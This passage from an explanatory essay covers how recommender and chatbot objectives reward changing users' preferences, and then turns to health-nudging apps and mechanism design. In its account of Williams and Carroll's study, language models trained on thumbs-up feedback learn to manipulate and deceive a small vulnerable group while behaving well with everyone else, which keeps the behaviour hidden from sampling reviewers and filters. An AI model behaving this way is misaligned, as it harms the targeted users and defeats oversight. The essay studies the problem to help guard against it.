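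$$\bar r_{\text{changed}} - \bar r_{\text{unchanged}} > \varepsilon$$

for some positive $\varepsilon$, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes her.

The reason is that changing her costs something once, while the gain arrives at every later step. If the cost is $C$ and the gain per step is $g$, the change pays as soon as $H > C/g$. For Bob, always showing conspiracies earns $100H - 200$ and doing nothing earns $10H$, so $C$ is 200, $g$ is 90, and the change pays once $H$ exceeds 2.2. (The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because doing nothing turns him back, but the arithmetic is the same.)

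This proves the logical part of Russell's claim about feeds that make people easier to predict. The empirical part remains open because the theorem doesn't establish how long is long enough, whether a real user has a more rewarding state to move to, or whether training would find the policy that moves her there.

### Why a short horizon is no cure

The theorem seems to be a reason to use short horizons, and they do help with some kinds of influence. A system that counts reward over only three steps can't learn a plan that takes ten, and influence that is rewarded slowly may not be worthwhile. However, short horizons don't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately.

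Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait. A misleading headline earns more reward than ordinary news at first, but it disillusions the reader, so everything shown afterwards earns less. Suppose news earns 5, clickbait earns 8, and anything shown to a disillusioned reader earns 2. A system that maximizes reward over one step chooses clickbait, but one that maximizes it over two steps chooses news, because news followed by clickbait earns 13 and clickbait followed by anything earns 10. If the two-step system replans at every step, it makes the same plan each time and never shows the clickbait. The longer horizon protects the reader in this example, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

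There may be no safe horizon length in between. In another constructed case, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influencing the person loses 10 at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so an operator who tested horizons of 5 and 20 steps would find nothing wrong. Lengthening the horizon to remove clickbait could also reward slower forms of influence, such as building a compulsive habit.

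### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

If the trouble is that wishes move, an operator might score everything by the wishes the person had at the start:

$$U_{\text{IR}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Carroll and colleagues show two flaws in the argument that the system would then have no reason to change her, since no later change affects the scoring.

The first is lock-in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. The best policy then keeps him one. If he drifts back by chance and now wants to be left alone, the best policy is to convert him again. Updating the reward function from time to time may not free him, because a locked-in Bob will report that he likes things as they are. A therapy chatbot with this objective could encourage a client's unhealthy ways of thinking because he endorsed them in his first session, even if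 he was about to start questioning them. (The term comes from a larger worry, that AI might fix the values of a whole society.)

Lock-in can also mean preventing someone from finding out what she likes. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a person enjoys only delivering soups, but would come to enjoy handling onions if she did it. A robot helper that maximises her initial reward has an incentive to stop her from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when the onion would raise the team's score. A helper that maximises real-time reward instead gains by blocking the plates until she takes up onions, because each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so handling onions offers more enjoyment.

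The other way is that the initial-reward objective can itself cause a change. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though an assistant could motivate him to. Becoming a poet would change his values, and he would then hate being one. An assistant that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he would later score each step at −10.

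The assistant may not be wrong to encourage Derek. He said he wanted to write a book even if it didn't make him happy, and plenty of people write books on those terms. The more serious complaint is that the objective gives the assistant no reason to let him stop, however miserable he becomes, because it counts only the preferences he had before he tried writing.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare these two objectives with six others. In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is short for $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$.

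| Objective | What the system maximises | Why it appeals | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | The person living through a moment judges it | Rewards moving people into states that give higher scores |
| Final | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | People often judge best in hindsight | Allows anything that the person approves of at the end |
| Initial | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | Later changes in the person don't alter the scoring | Lock-in, and changes like Derek's |
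| Natural-shift | $\sum_t \sum_\theta \Pr(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(t)$ | Follows the person as she would have developed alone | Gives up on helping her develop better, and can still change her |
| Constrained | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, using only policies that leave $\xi^\theta$ distributed as under inaction | Rules out influence altogether | May permit little besides doing nothing |
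| Myopic | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$, one step at a time | The system can't plan to change later wishes | Clickbait, and weaker performance |
| Privileged | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ for one chosen $\theta^*$ | Follows the judgement that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every $R_\theta$ rates at least as high as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on | No version of the person would rather the system didn't exist | One dissenting version can block everything |

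"ParetoUD" stands for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if $EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$ for every state $\theta$ that the person could reach, where $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward that a person in state $\theta$ expects from $\pi$. This requirement resembles asking users of two designs to judge both. It is also close to a condition that Carroll and colleagues take from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, that people should agree both before and after a nudge that it is beneficial.

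With some simplifying assumptions, several of these objectives are already in use under other names. Training a recommender on engagement resembles the real-time objective. Training a chatbot on people's ratings resembles the final objective, because raters judge an answer after it may already have persuaded them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why chatbots flatter users.

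Adding a case where influence looks welcome helps show how the objectives behave. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her every time, including when she is tired. The table gives the best policy for each case, assuming Bob and Diana start in their natural states and at least three steps remain.

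| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait, two steps | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait | Nudge her |
| Final | Convert him | Make him a poet | News | Nudge her |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
| Constrained | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News | Leave her alone |
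| Myopic | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News | Leave her alone |

The privileged objective isn't in the table because its best policy depends entirely on which $\theta^*$ somebody has chosen.

### Is there really no good objective?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either invites undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. Their evidence is a set of counterexamples with a handful of states and invented scores. These can prove that no objective on the list is safe everywhere, which is their only purpose, but an operator can't use them to estimate how often an objective would go wrong in its own product. Better data about people wouldn't remove the problem, though, because in the examples the system already knows every version of the person perfectly.

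The comparison of Bob and Diana is the best argument for the conclusion, because their scores are identical. Diana's tired self rates nudging at −100 and her energised self rates it at 100, just as the two Bobs do. Any objective calculated from the scores alone, whether or not it is among the eight, has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so it can't satisfy a reader who wants the system to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone.

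One reply is that the scores omit relevant facts. Diana may have signed up for a trainer knowing that she would resent it at times, while Bob never asked anyone to convert him. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description is incomplete but doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant for a system that deals with all of life. They are probably right about a general-purpose assistant. The problem is easier for a narrow product, because its operator can ask the user beforehand which influence she wants and use her answer as the privileged standard. The video app's user has already given such an answer by setting a bedtime.

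Whether ParetoUD is too cautious also depends on the product. Bob's current self rates each conspiracy video 110 points worse than inaction, so he vetoes every policy that includes one, which seems fine. In the video app, though, the user at 23:55 could veto a bedtime reminder that she asked for at breakfast. ParetoUD does allow some influence. Taylor, another of the invented people, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. But people seldom agree with themselves so completely. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that ParetoUD makes alignment trivial without some added standard for judging changes in preferences, and that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself. The first point is fair for a tutor or a therapist, whose purpose is to change people. It is less troubling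 for a feed, where the user loses rather little by falling back on a neutral arrangement.

ParetoUD can also be less cautious than its reputation suggests. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and aims for two. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three, and since he always falls one short, he then drinks two. ParetoUD permits this because Charlie would prefer two units to one whichever target he had. Yet the score he experiences drops from −1 to −5 a day, entirely because of the anxiety, since he still misses his target by one. Each version of Charlie compares only the amounts of water, not being calm with being anxious. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their formalism can't directly express preferences about being changed. So the guarantee that no version of the person objects doesn't rule out harm from the change itself.

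### Penalising the shift

An operator can't wait for a perfect objective, and researchers have tried more modest repairs. One is to estimate how much a recommender would change people and penalize it for that change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) does this in three steps.

1. They fit a model of users to past interactions. The model infers preferences that nobody can observe directly, and learns how those preferences move in response to what people see.
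2. They run a proposed recommender against the model before launch and compare the resulting preferences with "safe shifts". One reference point is the preferences users had at the start. Another is the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.
3. They train the recommender with a penalty for moving away from these safe shifts.

The simplest such objective is $J(\pi) - \lambda D(\pi)$, where $J$ is the original objective, $D$ is the estimated distance from safe shifts, and $\lambda$ sets how much engagement the operator will give up to reduce that distance.

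In simulation, penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than unpenalised ones, whether or not they planned ahead. The estimates made before launch also correlated strongly with the true values and ranked the recommenders correctly. Only a simulation can provide true values, because real preferences have no ground truth. With real users, researchers can verify only whether the model predicts what they do next.

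The penalty has some of the weaknesses of the natural-shift objective. It treats a growing love of documentaries the same as a growing need for cliffhangers if the two shifts are equally large. Random recommendations are a strange way to model a person left alone, and a user who saw only random videos might become bored with the whole medium. As with the adversaries of Dezfouli and colleagues, training may also exploit errors in the model of people, causing a large real shift while the estimated shift stays small.

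### Cutting the path through the person

Another approach is to stop rewarding the system for effects it achieves by changing the person. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) mark part of a causal diagram as a "delicate" state that the system should have no incentive to control. The system then gets credit only for effects that follow approved paths in the diagram. A simulation compares each candidate action with a baseline action, assuming that the delicate variables take the values they would have had naturally.

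In the video app, the delicate state would be the user's own view of when she ought to sleep. Suppose the app is scored on viewing time and can offer a cliffhanger serial or a stand-alone film. She would watch the serial for 40 minutes tonight, or the film for 45. The serial would also weaken her commitment to a midnight bedtime, so she would watch 200 minutes over the following week instead of 150. Under an ordinary objective, the serial scores higher, by 240 to 195. A path-specific objective calculates next week's viewing as if her views hadn't changed, so the serial scores 40 + 150 = 190 and the app offers the film, which still scores 195.

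The method makes the system indifferent to her views but does not protect them. If the serial had earned 50 minutes tonight, the app would have offered it, with 200 against 195, and her attachment to midnight would have weakened just the same. The objective no longer rewards that change, but it can still occur as a side effect. Removing the instrumental incentive can therefore leave an influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' broader sense. The approach assumes that side effects are usually milder than effects a system has an incentive to produce. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt formalise the condition for this as "stability". Carroll and colleagues point out that the recommender in Farquhar et al.'s simulation doesn't appear to meet it.

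The operator also needs the right diagram. If the app can change the user's mood, and her mood affects her views about sleep, then marking only her views as delicate still lets the app be rewarded for changing them through her mood. But the operator can combine a path-specific objective with a penalty, which discourages side effects that the objective ignores.

### Horizons hidden in retraining

These repairs assume that the operator knows what training rewards, and knowing this takes more than reading the objective. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender whose operator judges it by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can do better by learning what people like or by changing the people whose clicks it predicts. They call such a change in people an auto-induced distributional shift. They call an incentive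 hidden when the learner behaves as if the incentive weren't there. Changing the learning algorithm or the training routine can reveal a hidden incentive, even though the written objective stays the same.

Carroll and colleagues show how this could happen in a feed that looks entirely short-sighted.

1. A model predicts, for each video the app might show now, how long the whole session will last.
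2. The app shows the video with the highest prediction.
3. The operator records the sessions that follow, retrains the model on them, and repeats.

The app never plans beyond the next video, but each prediction includes the effects of whatever the app will do later in the session. Each round of retraining therefore produces a policy that improves on the last one, a standard procedure called policy iteration. If the predictions are accurate enough, it ends at the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. The true horizon is then the longest period that any of the metrics covers. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube was maximising session watch time in 2016 with a system that looked myopic.

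This complicates the choice of signals, because a system that repeatedly retrains on whether people return after several weeks may come to optimize for outcomes several weeks ahead, which gives it more opportunities to influence people. Real platforms retrain on noisy predictions, filter and reorder the results, and serve a changing population. Carroll and colleagues note that researchers have yet to study how much these conditions weaken the effect.

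The operator's launch decisions can also reward changing people. Suppose a team trains ten versions of the app, each rewarded for one evening at a time, and keeps the one with the best morning answers over a month. A version that gradually gets people to want later bedtimes will tend to win.

### What happens when systems train on simulated users

Two sets of simulations have tested whether learning algorithms find such policies. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) built a simple media recommender and simulated users whose tastes responded to what it showed them. They trained the recommender with Q-learning, the rule Dan and Loewenstein used to imitate players, but used it to estimate the long-run reward of each recommendation. The recommender learned to recommend items that shifted the users' content preferences, which Kasirzadeh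 and Evans call user tampering.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment shows that if users change according to a rule, a standard algorithm will find and exploit it without any special incentive to do so. The experiment can't show that real people change the way its users did, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that rule themselves. They also argue that remedies for similar kinds of tampering don't carry over to users. Engineers can try to shield a sensor from the robot it scores, but they can't shield users from a recommender, which has to reach them to do its job.

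Language models make the possibility more immediate, because companies can train them on users' thumbs-up ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users in settings that resembled practical use. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the feedback, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

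Training can teach a model to manipulate people even if manipulation works on only 2% of them. The model sees the conversation before it answers, so it can treat people differently. If it manipulated everyone, the other 98% would rate it lower. If it manipulates only the 2%, it loses no reward from the others and its average reward rises slightly. Training then reinforces the manipulation because it raises the average.

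Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to catch. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from those users. Reading about 150 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one, but the reader would still have to recognise it as manipulation. Average satisfaction wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it goes up.

Williams and Carroll discuss two possible remedies, continuing ordinary safety training alongside the feedback and using another language model to filter out problematic answers. With either one, the objective still rewards a thumbs-up however the model obtains it. A filter removes only the manipulation it detects, so the manipulation it misses stays in training, and further training on thumbs-ups can make it more common.

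The users in this experiment were also models, and real people may be harder to read or quicker to object. But the experiment needed no unusual setup, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered real users too much. An operator that wants to learn from thumbs-ups would do better to use them to find faults for a person to examine than to train the model to get more of them.

### Rewriting the bedtime score

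Naming a specific bedtime in the video app's morning question removes much of the reward for changing people. The user can give the same answer to "Did you stop by midnight, the bedtime you set on Sunday?" whether or not the app has since changed her mind. If the operator scores each night against the bedtime in force before that evening began, and counts only that night and the next morning, the app can't raise tonight's score by getting her to choose a later bedtime tomorrow. This is the initial-reward objective applied to one night and the next morning at a time. She can replace the goal any day, so the objective can't hold her to an old one for long.

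The short horizon brings back the clickbait problem. An app that frightened her into closing it would score well tonight but might lose her trust by the weekend. The list of excluded means has to rule out such tactics, because the score doesn't penalize them. A path-specific score would add little, since the short horizon already removes the path through tomorrow's bedtime. Side effects are still possible, so the operator should track the bedtimes people set as a separate figure that never enters training. If those bedtimes drift later than they do with the neutral screen, something in the app is still influencing them.

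When the operator chooses between versions of the app, it should score every version against the bedtimes people had set before the comparison started. Otherwise a version that persuades people to move their bedtime to one o'clock will look better at helping them stick to it. The operator should also look separately at the few percent of users whose sleep got worse, since an improved average can hide serious harm to them.

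## Building a system around a goal the user has set

The rewritten score defines a good night for the video app's user, but the app still has to work out when to remind her, how often, and what to do once she stops noticing the reminders. Health researchers have worked on such questions for about a decade, with phone apps that help people walk more or brush their teeth properly. This kind of app, called a just-in-time adaptive intervention, repeatedly decides whether to offer help and which kind, based on the person's current situation. It learns how to support the goal but doesn't change the goal itself.

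### The parts of the design

HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, has gone through four trials since 2015. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version, for people with mildly raised blood pressure. Oralytics sends prompts to dental patients who use an electric toothbrush with sensors. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it ran. The last column of the table is an invented design for the video app.

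| Part | HeartSteps, second version | Oralytics | Bedtime helper for the video app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision points | Five times a day chosen by the user, about 2.5 hours apart | An hour before the user's usual morning and evening brushing | The end of each video after 23:00 |
| Available actions | Suggest some activity, or send nothing | Send a prompt, or send nothing | Show a plain end screen, a reminder, or the time at which the next video would end |
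| Context | Location, temperature, recent steps, recent suggestions | Time of day, the past week's brushing and prompts, use of the app the day before | Minutes left until her bedtime, recent reminders |
| Near-term outcome | Steps in the next 30 minutes | Seconds of good brushing | Whether she stops by her bedtime |
| Exploration | Random, with the chance of a suggestion kept away from 0 and 1 | Random, with a learned chance of a prompt | Random, among the three screens only |

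The designers, rather than the algorithm, also decide when the system must do nothing. HeartSteps sends no suggestion if its sensors indicate that the user may be driving. In its first trial, it also sent none if the user was already walking or had stopped walking within the last 90 seconds, according to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020). The video app could similarly let its user turn off reminders for an evening.

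Participants in these trials accept a goal that the researchers wrote, such as brushing for two minutes twice a day. They have more say over the timing, though the times they give may not match their actual routines. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) uses brushing records from Oralytics to compare how well the times people gave and the times an algorithm adapts match when they actually brushed. Even if a system could predict a person's brushing better than she can, that would give it no better basis than hers for deciding whether she should brush.

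### Randomising every prompt

The researchers test whether prompts work by running a micro-randomised trial, in which software randomly decides at every decision point whether to send each person a prompt. They then compare what people do after a prompt with what they do when none is sent. The first HeartSteps trial had only 37 participants, but five decision points a day for 42 days gave the researchers 7,770 occasions to compare. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports a 0.6 probability of a suggestion on each occasion. Liao and colleagues report 0.30, perhaps because they count only suggestions to walk and not those to break up sitting.

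Randomising so often also shows whether prompts become less effective over time. By day 29 of that trial, the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the walking suggestions. People may have got used to the suggestions or grown tired of them, and the second version of HeartSteps tries to allow for both.

A micro-randomised trial is less informative about the whole day. If a suggestion at noon brings forward a walk that the person would have taken at six, they walk more in the next half hour but no more over the day. Researchers can detect this only if they include a group that receives no prompts.

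### How the algorithm decides

Both systems use a method called Thompson sampling, which makes the chance of a prompt depend on how sure the system is that the prompt will help. The system describes the situation $s$ by a short list of features $f(s)$, such as location and recent activity, and estimates the benefit of a prompt as a weighted sum $f(s)^\top\beta$. It doesn't commit to one set of weights $\beta$. It keeps a probability distribution over them, which becomes narrower as data arrive. In HeartSteps, the chance of a suggestion is

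$$\pi = \Pr\big(f(s)^\top \beta > \eta(x)\big),$$

where $\eta(x)$ is the estimated later cost of a suggestion to someone who has recently received an amount $x$ of them. Suppose the estimated benefit is 50 steps, give or take 20, and the cost is 40. The benefit then exceeds the cost with a probability of about 69%, so the app sends the suggestion 69% of the time. If more data narrow the uncertainty to 5 steps, the figure rises to 98%. The system therefore experiments most where it knows least.

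HeartSteps updates its estimates every night for each participant separately, starting from the first trial's results. Oralytics updates once a week and uses one set of weights for everybody, because 140 decisions per person are too few to learn much about an individual. In simulations based on the trial, Trella and colleagues found that the shared version produced an average of 69.7 seconds of good brushing, compared with 69.4 for separate versions. Oralytics is personalised mostly in the sense that its prompts respond to a person's situation, since it doesn't learn a separate rule for each person.

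### Charging for each prompt

A prompt can increase a user's step count today but make later prompts less effective. An algorithm that counts only the next half hour of steps leaves out this later effect and sends too many prompts. An algorithm that plans over weeks could include it, but would need more data than a short trial provides, and a long horizon can also reward slower ways of changing people. Both systems keep a short horizon and subtract a penalty for the burden on the user.

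HeartSteps does this with a running total called dosage. At each decision point the old total shrinks by 5%, and it rises by 1 if the user has received a suggestion since the last one:

$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + \mathbb{1}[\text{suggestion sent}]$$

Suppose a suggestion adds 100 steps if the user has had none recently, and each unit of dosage reduces that effect by 4 steps. (These numbers are invented, and HeartSteps uses the logarithm of the step count instead.) If the app sends suggestions at three of the five daily decision points, dosage averages 0.6 / 0.05 = 12, so a typical suggestion adds 100 − 48 = 52 steps.

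1. One extra suggestion raises dosage by 1 at the next decision point, by 0.95 at the one after, and so on. Over the 35 decision points of the next week this comes to $(1 - 0.95^{35})/0.05 \approx 16.7$ units.
2. The app will send a suggestion at 60% of those points, and each loses 4 steps per unit. The loss over the week is 16.7 × 0.6 × 4 ≈ 40 steps.
3. A typical suggestion scores 52 − 40 = 12, so it is worth sending. On a wet evening, when a suggestion would add only 30 steps, the score is −10, and the app should send nothing.

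An algorithm without the cost term would send the wet-evening suggestion because it would add 30 steps. If the algorithm ended up sending a suggestion at all five decision points each day, dosage would rise to 20 and each suggestion would add only 20 steps. That is 100 steps a day, compared with 156 from three suggestions a day. The half-hour data would still show an increase in steps after every suggestion.

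Oralytics has a simpler cost, which its designers wrote by hand. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, give the reward as

$$R_t = Q_t - C_t, \qquad Q_t = \min(B_t - P_t,\ 180),$$

where $B_t$ is the number of seconds the person brushed and $P_t$ the number of seconds she pressed too hard. The limit of 180 removes any reward for getting people to brush for ever longer. The cost $C_t$ is zero when the system sends nothing. When it sends a prompt, it pays $\xi_1$ if the person has lately averaged more than 111 seconds of good brushing and received prompts more than about half the time. It pays a further $\xi_2$ if she has received them more than about 80% of the time, however well she brushes.

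The sizes of $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ rest on little evidence. The team tuned them in simulations, but its earlier brushing records came from people who had never received a prompt, so the designers had to assume how much prompts would annoy the simulated users.

In both designs, burden is the only later effect of a prompt that the system takes into account. The system therefore can't gain by slowly changing what someone wants, which is an advantage over lengthening the horizon. However, burden counts only because it reduces later walking or brushing. Trella and colleagues judge their algorithm by brushing alone, so irritating prompts don't count against it if the person keeps responding. The video app should also let its user set a maximum number of reminders per night.

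### What the trials found

The Oralytics trial followed 79 patients from Los Angeles dental clinics for 70 days each between September 2023 and July 2024. A software fault spoiled the data from seven of them. Trella and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm had actually learned anything by rerunning it in simulations where prompts had no effect in a given situation and comparing its estimates with those from the real trial.

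There was real evidence that prompts helped in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. The algorithm had also correctly learned that prompts didn't help in the morning for people who brushed almost ideally, received prompts often and had opened the app the day before. For poor brushers in the morning, the estimated benefit of prompts rose during the trial, but simulations in which prompts had no effect produced much the same pattern, so the rise alone doesn't show that prompts helped.

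This analysis can't show whether Oralytics improved brushing overall. The trial's primary results should answer that, but they do not seem to have appeared. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists a follow-up trial with 230 people, running from January 2026 to September 2027. All participants record their brushing with an electric toothbrush and an app, but only one group receives the coaching.

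*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study, and comes from Google. It enrolled 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers for 60 days and analysed data from 7,711 of them. One group received no extra nudges. The others got one message a day, in the morning or afternoon, on one of six themes such as planning or the benefits of exercise. Software chose the message at random for one group and by a fixed rule based on an opening survey for another. For the last group, it used a learning algorithm whose reward was the relative change in steps over the following 24 hours.

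| Learned nudges compared with | Extra steps a day, month 1 | Extra steps a day, month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No nudges | 296 | 210 |
| Random nudges | 218 | 147 (not significant) |
| Nudges chosen by survey | 238 | 135 (not significant) |

The researchers had named four month 2 comparisons as their main test, and none was significant. The comparison of learned nudges with no nudges was significant, but it wasn't one of the four. The researchers registered the trial after it had begun, and the analysis leaves out more than 40% of the people enrolled. The group without nudges walked 390 more steps a day in month 1 than before the study, which is more than the learned nudges added. The extra 210 steps is about a tenth of a standard deviation, within the range that Maier and colleagues' correction did not rule out for ordinary nudges.

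Lee and colleagues' day-by-day model doesn't establish that the advantage of learned nudges shrank. Daily steps fell by about 4.5 each day in the group without nudges, and the further decline of 0.6 among people with learned nudges could easily be chance. If the advantage did shrink, Lee and colleagues suggest it was because the reward counted only the immediate response. That is plausible, since the reward had nothing like the dosage penalty in HeartSteps.

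Members of the survey group said at the start what kept them from exercising and received more messages about those obstacles, yet they did no better than people who received random messages. Some messages depended on pavements or stairs that weren't nearby. People may also face different obstacles at work and at home, or from one week to the next. The video app's user can state her bedtime once and change it when she likes, but her answers to a single questionnaire about why she stays up would probably soon be out of date.

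### Accuracy against learning

Someone who gets a walking prompt already knows how to walk. Someone with a hard decision to make may want the right answer now, or may want to become better at finding it, and these can call for different help. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, trained systems for each aim. Their participants had to choose the better of two sets of exercises for an invented person, who might have osteoporosis or want to become more flexible. For each question the system could choose one of four kinds of assistance:

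- no help
- an explanation without a recommendation, for instance that swimming suits people with osteoporosis because it is low-impact
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that reveals the recommendation and explanation on request

The researchers made the recommendation wrong about a quarter of the time. They first collected data from 142 people, who each answered 24 questions with randomly assigned kinds of assistance and 9 without any. The system then learned from this fixed record, which is what "offline" means here. Nobody had to be the subject of its early mistakes, and the researchers could inspect the policy before using it. The reward was

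$$r = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\,d,$$

where $p$ is 1 if the person answers the present question correctly and $d$ is 1 if she later answers a question on the same topic correctly without help. Suppose that a recommendation leads to 80% correct answers now and 55% later, and an explanation alone to 65% now and 70% later. With $\lambda = 0$ the recommendation wins, with $\lambda = 1$ the explanation does, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ they tie at 0.675. Whoever sets $\lambda$ decides what the help is for.

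The policies also considered "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking. To maximise accuracy, the system mostly showed recommendations that were right and withheld or hid those that were wrong. To maximise learning among people who enjoy thinking less, it favoured explanations without recommendations. Buçinca and colleagues then tested the policies on new participants. "Standard help" in the table means a recommendation with an explanation every time.

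| Experiment and group | Answers with help | Later answers without help |
|---|---|---|
| First (316 people), enjoy thinking less | Accuracy policy beat standard help, but not the learning policy | Learning policy beat the accuracy policy, but not standard help |
| First, enjoy thinking more | Accuracy policy beat both | No significant difference |
| Second (964 people), both groups | Accuracy policy beat the learning policy, standard help, explanations alone and random help | No significant difference between policies overall |

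People who enjoy thinking got 75% of answers right with the accuracy policy in the first experiment, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone. The benefit to learning appeared only among people who enjoy thinking less, and only in the first experiment. In the second, people with the learning policy were less accurate and did not learn measurably more. Buçinca and colleagues point out that this experiment had 15 practice questions instead of 21, and that few ways of teaching people through advice are known to work. A policy that weighted both aims equally did not do significantly worse than either specialised policy, although a small loss is possible.

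The accuracy policy looks better here than it would in practice, because the system had access to whether each recommendation was right and could use that to decide when to withhold it. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A real adviser can at best estimate its own reliability, so it would sometimes withhold good advice or show bad advice.

The aims can also conflict within a single kind of help. In the second experiment, people who get less enjoyment from thinking learned more from explanations alone than from standard help, but they also followed the AI's mistakes more often. Giving them a choice wouldn't necessarily have solved this. In the first set of data, such people pressed the button for help only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others.

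Buçinca and colleagues argue that the people who use such a system, rather than their managers, should set its objective. The video app's user could face a similar choice between help with stopping tonight and practice at stopping by herself. The experiments are a poor guide to how such practice would affect her skill over years, since a session in the larger one took about 14 minutes.

### What a commercial feed lacks

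HeartSteps and Oralytics each have a goal that people accept before the system starts learning, and both measure an outcome that occurs outside the app. In Oralytics, a toothbrush records brushing whether or not anyone looks at the phone, so the system can't score well just by holding someone's attention. A feed usually starts without a stated goal and is scored by how much people use it, which makes it hard to tell whether it is helping them or just keeping them on the feed.

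Participants in the trials agreed to let researchers try to change a named behaviour for a set period, under a protocol that an ethics board had approved. Oralytics had to run without major changes to its algorithm, because American rules for publicly funded trials require researchers to register the intervention beforehand. By contrast, people who join a feed accept general terms, and the operator can change the ranking at any time afterwards.

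The university teams had no revenue that depended on how long people used their apps. Google's position is less clear-cut because it sells Fitbit devices and benefits if people keep wearing them, but it rewarded its algorithm for steps rather than screen time. Most feed operators make money from attention, so they have a reason to prefer the version that keeps people's attention.

The video app can meet most of these conditions for its bedtime helper. Its user has set a goal and can agree to reminders, and the app can prompt her in the morning to report how the evening went. But the app can record only when she closed it, not when she fell asleep, and its operator still earns more if she watches longer, so a helper that works reduces the company's revenue.

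## Learning rules for a group and putting them to its vote

The bedtime helper follows one person's goal. Suppose its user shares her account and living-room television with three flatmates who like to watch until 1 a.m. A single autoplay setting has to serve all four, and the standards for judging whether an arrangement benefits one person don't settle how to weigh her sleep against their entertainment. Online markets and tax systems raise the same problem with more people and more money.

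Economists call the design of shared rules mechanism design. A mechanism turns what people do into what each of them gets, as an auction turns bids into a sale. People change their behaviour when the rules change, so the designer has to predict their response as well as decide which outcome is best. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried to predict the response by imitating people and to decide which outcome was best by letting people vote.

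### Four players and a shared fund

Participants played an investment game in groups of four, with one "head" player and three "tail" players assigned at random. Each round, the head player received 10 coins and the tail players each received the same smaller amount, except in the equal version, where everyone received 10. Each player privately put some coins into a fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players.

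If the rule divides the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing, although all four would gain if everyone contributed. Koster and colleagues first watched 756 people play under three rules from political philosophy.

| Rule | What a player gets from the fund | What people did over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | An equal share | Contributed less and less |
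| Libertarian | 1.6 times her own contribution | Contributed more, but the head player stayed far ahead |
| Liberal egalitarian | A share that depends on what fraction of her coins she put in | Tail players learned to contribute; the head player's contributions stayed flat when the others had less |

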